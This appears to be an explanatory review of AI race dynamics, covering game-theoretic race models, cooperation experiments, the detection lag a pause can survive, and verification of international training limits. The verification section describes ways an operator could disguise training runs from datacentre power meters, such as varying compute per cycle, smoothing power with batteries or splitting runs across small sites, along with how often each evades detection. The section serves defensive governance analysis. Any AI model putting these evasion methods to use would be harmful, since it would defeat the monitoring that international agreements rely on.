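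The value of this kind of reflection depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions normally follows 98% of the AI's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, but only 93% and 60% if they answer before seeing the AI's answer (all four figures are invented). With an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, answering first raises the person's accuracy from about 72% to 77%. With one that is wrong 10% of the time, it lowers accuracy from about 89% to 88%. If all mistakes are equally bad, answering first is worthwhile when the AI is wrong more than about once in every seven answers. If accepting a bad recommendation is much worse than rejecting a good one, as it might be for an irreversible release, answering first is worthwhile even with a more accurate AI.

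### Does reflection make people more cooperative?

An influential series of experiments found that people cooperated less when they stopped to think, which suggests that patient tools could make AI developers less willing to pause. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) put people in groups of four and gave them 40 cents each. Each person could contribute money to a common pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Someone who contributed all 40 cents got 20 back, while each of the other three also gained 20. If everyone contributed everything, they would all end up with 80 cents, but each person could do better by keeping the money and sharing in what the others gave.

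People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and his colleagues argued that people develop a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and that they need time to notice that the habit loses them money in a single anonymous game.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) coordinated an attempt by 21 laboratories to repeat one of the main experiments. When they included everyone, the people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. When they followed the original analysis and excluded everyone who broke the time limits, the people under pressure contributed about 10 points more.

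The two results differ because about 66% of the people under time pressure answered too late, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early. Suppose a third of people are naturally quick and contribute 60% of their money, the rest contribute 45%, and the time limit has no effect on anyone. The average contribution is then 50%. If the researchers count only people who answer in time, they will see contributions of 60% under pressure and about 50% with a delay, a ten-point difference that the time limit didn't cause.

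Reviews of the wider research also disagree. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants and found 17.3% more cooperation when experiments encouraged intuition, in games where cooperating didn't benefit the player. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven et al., 2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer detectable after excluding six experiments that prompted people to rely on emotion rather than reason.

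Kvarven and colleagues are more convincing, particularly because the 21-laboratory replication had fixed its methods in advance. Telling people to follow their emotions may also make them think the researchers want them to be generous. But even if Rand is right, his result has little bearing on AI races. He found no significant difference in games where cooperating could be in the player's interest, and developers who deal with each other repeatedly are closer to that situation, especially when they can respond quickly to each other's moves. So there is no good reason to expect reflection by itself to make developers more or less cooperative. It could still change their minds by showing them that they had misunderstood their rival or underestimated a danger.

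### With one afternoon left

Suppose the laboratory in the first example has an afternoon and the following morning before it must decide on its release. Each person could first write down their estimate of the chance of a serious failure, before seeing anyone else's figure or the AI's. They could then hold a pre-mortem, answer the question again in the morning and average all the answers. Experiments on individuals support both the averaging and the independent first answers. The pre-mortem is supported by experiments on groups, mainly as a way to produce a better list of risks and better proposals. Only the cadets' exercises suggest that it also improves results in action.

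The leadership would do better to judge the exercise by what the team changed than by how long the list is or how much less sure everyone feels about the plan. Many of the pre-mortem experiments measured only list length or confidence. The game developers suggest that a pre-mortem is most likely to fail at getting the team to change something, so the leadership could also decide before the session which findings would postpone the release. That would make it harder to write down problems and solutions and then release the same model on the same day.

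## Does better information about rivals and stakes tighten an AI race?

A pre-mortem may persuade a developer that its next release is too risky, but the developer may go ahead anyway if it thinks a rival is about to overtake it. AI tools could make such beliefs more accurate. One well-known model of AI races suggests that more accurate beliefs would make a disaster more likely, but in a later revision of the model they often make one less likely. The two models make different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth.

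### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. **Capability.** The model gives each team a capability at random, anywhere between 0 and some maximum.
2. **Safety.** Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. **Score.** A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
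4. **Outcome.** The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

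Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If both are completely safe, the rival loses and gets a payoff of 0.5. But it could win and get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just below 0.8. The leader can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.8, but then the rival has a reason to cut further.

| Leader's safety | Safety at which the rival draws level | Rival's payoff from overtaking | Rival's payoff from losing |
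|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The process stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%, because the rival no longer gains by overtaking. If the leader had been 0.5 ahead, it could have stayed completely safe, because the rival would have gained nothing by cutting its own safety to the 0.5 needed to overtake.

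In general, overtaking a leader with safety *s* and a lead of Δ is worth *s* − Δ, and losing to it is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ / *e*

so the leader's safety falls in proportion to its lead. Strictly, the teams in the model choose once and at the same time, so the table shows how they would reason. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could end up in the same place through a series of small cuts.

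### Why ignorance can be safer

Now suppose neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.5. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.03 would raise a team's chance of winning by two percentage points, and winning is worth 0.75 more than losing, so the team's expected payoff would rise by 0.015. But the cut would also add 0.03 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, which would lower that payoff by 0.015. The two effects cancel, so both teams stay at 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

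If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care because they will probably win anyway. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6, however capable its rival is.

Armstrong's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

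| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. But with less enmity, publicity can be slightly safer than private knowledge, as the second row shows.

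Making capabilities public is worse than keeping them private when capability varies a lot, because two teams are close in capability more often than they are both weak. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 10 and enmity is 1. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are below 2, which happens 4% of the time. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if its lead is less than 1, which happens 19% of the time.

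Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. In the first row, five ignorant teams would have a 70% chance of disaster instead of 25%. The exception is a race where teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is weak enough to take risks.

### What if the leader can lose?

In Armstrong's model, the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. If one of two states has a score *k* higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

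*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the result is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 88% of the time when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

Luck reduces the incentive to cut safety. Suppose two states know they are equally capable, and enmity is 1. When *m* is 5, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by only 1.25 percentage points. Each state stops cutting when its safety falls to 0.4, because the gain no longer outweighs the extra risk. With less luck, when *m* is 20, they don't stop until 0.1. With more luck, when *m* is 2 or less, they don't cut safety at all. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, two teams that know they are equally capable abandon safety completely.

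Solving the equations for other gaps, again with an enmity of 1, gives the following chances of disaster when both states know both capabilities:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Moderately decisive race (*m* = 5) | Highly decisive race (*m* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 59% |
| 1 | 17% | 14% |

Making capabilities public can weaken or intensify competition, depending on the gap it reveals. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. States that discover a narrow gap cut safety to get ahead. When capabilities are private, neither effect occurs, but a weak state cuts safety because it assumes it is probably behind, even if its rival is just as weak.

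Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. As a race becomes less decisive, states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, because small cuts to safety no longer gain them much. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publicity was the most dangerous condition only when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6. Below that, private knowledge was more dangerous. Total ignorance was never more dangerous than private knowledge.

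An *m* of 6 describes a very decisive race. A state that dropped every precaution would beat an equally capable and completely safe rival 99.8% of the time, and one that dropped half its precautions would win 95% of the time. Even above 6, making capabilities public may not add much risk. For the same enmity and range of capabilities, Armstrong's formulas give about a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are private or public.

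Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was behind in a close race, and President Eisenhower prioritised a satellite programme that he had been content to let run late. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The missile race shows the danger of secrecy, as the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had only four.

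The missile case also shows that correcting a mistake about a rival may not stop a build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. Perhaps the programme was too far along to stop, or perhaps fear of falling behind was never the only motive. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their model, so the examples don't test it.

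### Position, prize and danger

A tool that reports on a race can reveal a rival's position, the size of the prize or the size of the danger. A small addition to Armstrong's model shows how each affects safety. Suppose a disaster leaves everyone with −*C* instead of 0. When both teams know everything, the leader's safety becomes

*s* = Δ(1 + *C*) / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. The lead, Δ, is the rival's position, and *C* is the danger. Enmity, *e*, covers the prize, because it measures how much a team loses when its rival succeeds. In the earlier two-team example, the lead was 0.2, enmity was 0.5 and *C* was 0.

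| What both teams learn | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.4 | 60% |
| The rival is half as far behind as they thought | 0.2 | 80% |
| Losing would cost twice as much as they thought | 0.2 | 80% |
| A disaster would be worth −1 instead of 0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| All three | 0.2 | 80% |

The last row matters because one report can contain all three kinds of news. A developer that hears its rival's model can do AI research by itself learns that the rival is close, that winning may be worth more than it thought, and that the technology is more dangerous. In this example, the news about danger offsets only one of the other two.

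*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on position. In the experiment, 338 people played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After at least five rounds, the player who was ahead won a prize, but the more often they had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose everything. Players could always see each other's progress and previous choice.

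People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. The odds were roughly 1.8 times as high when the race was level and players had just played safe themselves. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another, and it didn't hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and they warn against treating them as proof of cause and effect.

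If people who are behind take more risks, a tool that reveals a wide gap may not calm a race as much as the models predict. However, players in the experiment could often catch up within a few rounds, so their gaps may not have been wide by the models' definition. All players also had the same information, so the experiment can't show whether hiding a rival's position would have made them more careful.

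The case that a bigger prize encourages racing rests mostly on argument. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people who want their country to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. A central assumption is that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. On this view, two countries face the kind of prisoner's dilemma Schelling described, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. If a country gained less from racing alone than from both holding back, it would do better to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

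Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would give a country such complete power. They argue that losing would be much less frightening if it didn't, because the losers could catch up or join forces. A tool that supported this view could slow a race, while one that forecast permanent dominance for the winner could speed it up. American politicians already talk about the prize in such terms. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US commission that called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. These statements show that belief in a huge prize and calls to race go together, but not that the belief causes the racing, since people who already want to race have a reason to exaggerate the prize.

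*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the risk that comes from competing for the lead from the risk that arises because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative model, three racing laboratories get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The contest for leadership explains about 65% of the extra risk from racing if full speed would bring a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it would bring a 25% chance. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements, but they suggest that information about the danger alone would leave much of the pressure to race in place.

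Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each one immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. This is compatible with Armstrong's finding because the two models concern different kinds of openness. A team in Armstrong's model learns how good its rival is, while a team in Gan's also learns how to do what the rival did, so nobody can get ahead. A public test score gives rivals only the first kind of information.

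Learning that the danger is greater should make developers more careful, and the formal models agree. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. They assume that a state which races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. By their formulas, the states' best choices depend on how bad a loss of control would be, compared with how good a safe win would be:

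- If it is less than about 1.6 times as bad, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- Above about 8.9 times, each does best to pause even if the other races.

In the middle range, better information about the danger can lead to a pause only if each state also believes that the other will pause. Greater doubt about whether superintelligence is possible lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a forecast that convinced both states it was possible could encourage them to race.

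The effect also depends on who learns about the danger. In the extended version of Armstrong's model, the leader's safety depends on how willing the rival is to take risks. If only the leader learns that a disaster would be worse than it thought, it still has to cut safety to stay ahead, because otherwise a less careful rival would win. If the rival learns this too, both can be more careful. A private risk assessment for the leading developer could therefore do less good than one that its closest competitor also believes.

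The experiment gives a reason to doubt that people respond strongly to danger. In a preplanned comparison, raising the maximum chance of losing everything from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose unsafe development. But that risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Both levels were also very high, so players may have seen them as much the same.

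### Do benchmarks and forecasts feed the race?

A capability benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, mainly shows developers where they stand relative to rivals. When a rival's new model scores almost the same as the leader's, both developers learn that the gap is narrow. In the race models, both developers then cut safety if the race is decisive enough. A public forecast that AGI is near may reveal both the prize and the danger. It could also make the race seem more decisive by persuading developers that they know what to build and that success depends on effort.

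Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that better information tightened the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results openly. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed and governments had become confident that a bomb was possible. The United States then greatly increased its spending and gave safety less weight. But the war had also become much more dangerous by then, so better estimates may not have been the main reason for these changes.

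Some evidence also counts against the idea that better information tightens a race. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their systems' capabilities while still investing significantly in safety, which Armstrong's model doesn't predict. But the laboratories might have invested even more if they had known less about each other. A better test would compare how long developers spent on safety testing before and after an unexpected benchmark result, which neither the race models nor the experiment does.

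A poor benchmark can mislead in either direction. Rendall and colleagues argue that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two developers may therefore both believe they are behind, which could make both hurry. A more accurate benchmark would then help by showing at least one of them that it was mistaken. But if the two were actually level, a more accurate benchmark would show them that.

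### What kind of race is it in 2026?

In 2026, developers can test each other's models after release, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms often keep the capabilities of their internal models private. Two developers with similar products could have very different internal models, or the one with the worse product could have the better internal model. Rankings of released models are therefore weak evidence of how close the race is, especially if developers are holding back their best models.

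It isn't clear that everyone is in the same race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a race to AGI had begun, despite the talk of one. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still wrote that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a tool that accurately reported China's plans might calm American fears.

People also disagree about how long a lead would last. Some researchers expect AI systems to speed up AI development, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Rendall and colleagues say this has arguably begun, because AI companies now rely heavily on AI to write code. They note that others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

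Evidence of how often developers have kept their leads could help settle this. In the simulation, publishing capabilities becomes the most dangerous condition when decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6. At that level, a developer whose lead equals a fifth of what it would gain by dropping all its precautions wins about 77% of the time. If similar leads had lasted only 60% of the time, decisiveness would be about 2, and publishing capabilities would probably reduce the risk. If they had lasted 90% of the time, decisiveness would be about 11, and publishing would be more worrying. Nobody can measure leads precisely in these units, but a record of how often developers have overtaken each other would be a useful start.

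The race that worries most researchers is the one to build AI that improves itself. It could be much more decisive than the competition to sell AI products, because the first developer to succeed might stay ahead permanently. A company with the second-best product can still make money and catch up with its next release. Developers are in both races at once, and openness that makes the commercial race safer could make the race to self-improving AI more dangerous. That danger will grow if AI does more of the research, so a policy of openness that is sensible now might not remain so.

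### One move each

Armstrong's model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which poorly fits an industry where several developers test and release powerful models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, they found that safety fell, because each side's caution slows only that side but benefits both. In the earlier case of two ignorant teams with an enmity of 1, each would choose a safety level of 0.375 instead of 0.75 if the loser's precautions mattered as much as the winner's.

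Both models also fix what each side knows before the race begins. Real developers can spy, keep quiet, boast or bluff, as Khrushchev did when he claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A developer may hide a breakthrough to avoid alarming its rivals, or exaggerate one to discourage them. A tool that analyzes public claims will therefore rely partly on information that rivals have chosen to present.

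The most important omission from Armstrong's model is time. Each side chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the other does, so a team can't begin cautiously and speed up only if its rival does. Roussel and colleagues accept that their own model has the same weakness, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that questions of observation and coordination over time can't arise in Armstrong's model.

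In these models, learning about a rival can only change how hard a developer competes. If developers can respond to each other, the same information could also let each hold back on condition that the other does. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, and find that self-interest alone can keep both at a safe pace if racing is dangerous enough. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

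## Does faster detection make a pause easier to keep?

When developers can respond to each other, one that breaks a pause has to consider how its rival will respond and how soon. Laboratory experiments suggest that letting players react faster can turn almost universal cheating into almost universal cooperation. But the players in those experiments could see exactly what their partners were doing, and AI developers can't.

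### Sixty seconds of temptation

The experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 10 points. If both defect, each earns *y*, which is less than 10. If only one defects, the defector earns *x*, which is more than 10, and the other player earns nothing. As in Schelling's example, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

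Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play four versions of this game for 60 seconds at a time. After each game the students moved on to a new, randomly chosen partner. A point was worth 5 cents. The sessions differed in how quickly players could respond to each other:

- **One-shot.** Players learned their partner's choice only when the 60 seconds were over.
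- **Eight stages.** Players learned it every 7.5 seconds and could then change their own.
- **Continuous.** Players could switch at any moment, and their partner saw the switch almost instantly.

The table shows the median share of time that both players cooperated, once they had played 12 games.

| Version | *x* | *y* | One-shot | Eight stages | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 4 | 0% | 75% | 93% |
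| Greater temptation | 18 | 4 | 0% | 50% | 89% |
| Milder punishment | 14 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Hard | 18 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 81% |

Quick responses work because they leave a defector little time to profit. In the hard version, a defector earns 8 extra points per minute until the partner responds, and after that 2 points per minute less than if both had kept cooperating. The median response in the continuous game took 0.62 seconds, so defecting gained about 0.08 points, or less than half a cent. Two and a half seconds of mutual defection would cancel that gain. In the eight-stage game, a defector gained a full point before the partner could respond, and it took four stages of mutual defection to cancel it. In the easy version, a single stage more than canceled the gain. That probably explains why eight stages supported cooperation in the easy version but not in the hard one.

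By the same calculation, a player in the hard continuous game gains by cheating only in about the last three seconds. The median pair stopped cooperating with about 2.5 seconds left.

Game theorists have long argued that cooperation should unravel in any game with a known end. Both players want to defect at the last moment, so each wants to defect slightly earlier, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea point out that this argument weakens when players can respond quickly. A player who defects much too early gives up a lot of cooperation, while one who never defects first loses at most (*x* + *y* − 10)*τ* compared with the best timing, where *τ* is the reaction lag as a fraction of the game. In the hard continuous game, that is 0.16 points, or less than a cent.

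They then tested the effect of the lag directly, by dividing the "greater temptation" version into anything from 2 to 60 stages. Their theory predicts that the median pair will cooperate for this share of the game:

*c* = 1 − √2 · *xτ* / (10 − *y*)

For this version, the formula predicts 93% with 60 stages, 72% with 15, 47% with eight and 0% with four or fewer. The results followed these predictions closely. But the formula assumes a particular family of strategies, and Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other strategies could also be stable and would lead to different predictions.

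Fast responses also made it easier to start cooperating. The computer chose each player's first action at random, so most pairs began with at least one player defecting. In the continuous game, 95% of those pairs reached mutual cooperation, typically within three seconds. A player who cooperated first and got no response could switch back with almost no loss. When a player broke off cooperation with more than ten seconds left, the pair eventually resumed cooperating in 85% of cases.

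### When nobody knows the end date

A pause in AI development might have no fixed end, or might collapse for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) compared games of known length with games that could end at any moment. In the main comparison, 192 participants, mostly students in Bologna, each played 23 games against different partners. The games of known length lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, and the others lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average.

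| Length | Median cooperation, known end | Median cooperation, random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 79% | 47% |

A random end made no difference in the long games but greatly reduced cooperation in the short ones. This was surprising because in games played in separate rounds, people usually cooperate more when they don't know which round will be the last.

Bigoni and colleagues think this happened because people learned more slowly which strategy earned the most. Some of the short random games ended before the victim of a defection could respond, so defecting sometimes looked like a good idea. They estimate that a player who always defected against a partner willing to cooperate earned 0.48 points per second in the short random games, compared with 0.14 in the short games with a known end. Mutual cooperation earned 1 point per second. In a further experiment,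 the games varied in length in the same way, but players knew each length beforehand. The results suggested that not knowing the length slowed learning more than the variation in length did.

Players in the short random games took an average of about 1.6 seconds to respond to a partner who defected from the start, so the expected length of the game was about 12 times the reaction lag. In the long random games, it was about 40 times the lag. A pause that developers expect to last a year, with a reaction lag of 30 days, has about the same ratio as the short games. The comparison is loose, and developers won't have the 23 practice rounds that players had, but it suggests that a fragile pause needs an especially short lag.

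### How much lag can a pause survive?

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the lag affects an open-ended pause. Suppose a developer gets 10 a year from mutual restraint, *x* a year from cheating while its rival holds back, and *y* a year once both are racing. It discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, so a gain *t* years away counts for e^(−*rt*) of its value. If the developer cheats, its rival starts racing after a reaction lag of *L* years, and the pause never resumes.

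Restraint is then worth 10/*r* in total. Cheating is worth

*x*(1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r* + *y*e^(−*rL*)/*r*

The first part is what the cheater gains before the response and the second is what it gets afterwards. Restraint is at least as good when

e^(−*rL*) ≥ (*x* − 10)/(*x* − *y*)

With the payoffs from the hard version of the game, *x* = 18 and *y* = 8, the right-hand side is 0.8. If *r* is 1, the pause holds as long as the lag is at most about 81 days.

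A discount rate of 1 is steep, since it makes a gain a year away worth only 37% as much as one today. But the rate can also include the chance that the pause ends for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government. If *r* were 0.1, the pause could hold despite a lag of more than two years.

So far, the rival's response stops the cheater from gaining any more. That wouldn't be true if the cheater could win the race outright before anyone responded, for example by building an AI that gave it a permanent lead. Suppose a cheater has a chance of doing this during the lag, at a yearly rate of 0.5, and a win is worth 100 in total, ten times as much as the whole pause. Cheating is now worth

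45.3 − 37.3e^(−1.5*L*)

and the longest lag the pause can survive falls to about 13 days.

The limit is so much lower because the chance of winning makes each day of undetected cheating more valuable, while the punishment stays the same. Once the rival responds, the cheater's future is worth 8 instead of 10, a loss of 2. Without the chance of winning, each day of undetected cheating was worth about 0.03 more than a day of open racing, so it took more than two months to gain 2. With that chance included, the daily gain is about 0.15, and it takes only about 13 days. The cheater has less than a 2% chance of winning in that time, but the prize is large enough to make the risk worthwhile.

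A developer would be easier to deter if it thought that winning could end in disaster. If it expected half of its possible wins to end that way and be worth nothing, a win would be worth 50 on average, and the pause could hold with a detection lag of about 25 days. Evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for faster detection, and vice versa.

Speed can't make up for violations that nobody ever detects. Suppose verifiers catch a cheater either immediately or never. With these numbers, they would have to catch at least 80% of cheaters if nobody could win outright, and about 95% if a cheater could. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows a related idea from cryptography. Verification can deter cheating without making it impossible, because cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being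 caught, exceeds the gain.

A short lag also makes it less risky to pause first. Suppose a developer stops training to see whether its rival will follow, and gets nothing until it either sees the rival stop or gives up. If finding out takes 30 days, the attempt is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 34% chance of following, but if it takes 10 days, an 11% chance is enough. This calculation leaves out the chance that the rival wins in the meantime, which would make a developer much less willing to try.

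### What could a verifier detect?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Neither country would take the other's word, so each would need a way to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that violations should ideally be very likely to be detected, and detected before a country gains a meaningful advantage. These correspond to the share of cheaters caught and the lag in the calculation above.

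Large training runs at a known site are the most promising target for detection. In a typical run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. Running a finished model for customers produces a much less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the training pattern even when its timing drifts. The method needs only a power meter that takes at least two readings a second and that the site's operator can't tamper with.

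In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. It raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods that had no large training run.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding a training run. Most barely worked. The best was to vary the amount of computing in each cycle, and the strongest version of this hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. But a cumulative test, which adds up the evidence from many periods, caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% more computing to get an equally good model.

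These results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet tested the method at a real one. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use that things other than training can produce. Kimpson and colleagues warn that running a finished model on a large batch of stored requests could look similar, as could some of the hardware's own power controls. An operator could also use batteries to smooth out its power use, and the verifier would then need another meter between the batteries and the chips.

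Other checks are slower by design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint and check whether it broke the rules. This could help settle a dispute about an alarm, but it wouldn't raise one.

A meter can't help at a site nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the paper estimates that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after further work.

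Satellites can find most large data centres by their cooling equipment, down to sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip). Detection quickly gets harder below that size. In one test, an image classifier found every site that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. A site equal to 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site equal to somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner were hiding it.

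A cheater might also split a large training run across several small sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose such a run.

Research into better algorithms is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls that amount "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips eventually, which would make it easier to find.

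Scher lists 28 possible ways to check that researchers follow the rules, including interviews, automated code review and rewards for whistleblowers. Most of these depend on someone talking or on inspectors looking in the right place, so they can't be guaranteed to work within 13 days, or even 81. Algorithmic progress could also make the detection lag more dangerous over time. If a smaller run can produce the same model, a cheater may need less time to win and have fewer chips to hide.

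Much of the verification equipment doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. In 2026, the US think tank IFP was still recommending that the government and industry build prototypes and a first fully verifiable data centre.

Even a perfect detector would eliminate only part of the lag, because someone still has to choose a response and carry it out. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how countries would respond to a violation. If detection takes one day but countries argue for three months before responding, the total lag is still more than 81 days.

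### Five minutes, a day or a week

If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues' cumulative test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that contained no large training run.

Suppose a pause covers 100 honest sites, and verifiers start a new cumulative test at each site every day. They could also send an inspector after each alarm. The inspection takes five days and clears 99% of false alarms (both figures are invented).

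| Check before responding | Time taken | False alarms per year, all sites |
|---|---|---|
| One five-minute period | 5 minutes | About 105,000 |
| Day-long test | 1 day | About 55 |
| Day-long test and inspection | 6 days | About 0.5 |

If developers resumed training whenever the day-long test raised an alarm, the pause would last less than a week on average, even if nobody cheated. If they waited for the inspector, false alarms would end it only about once every two years.

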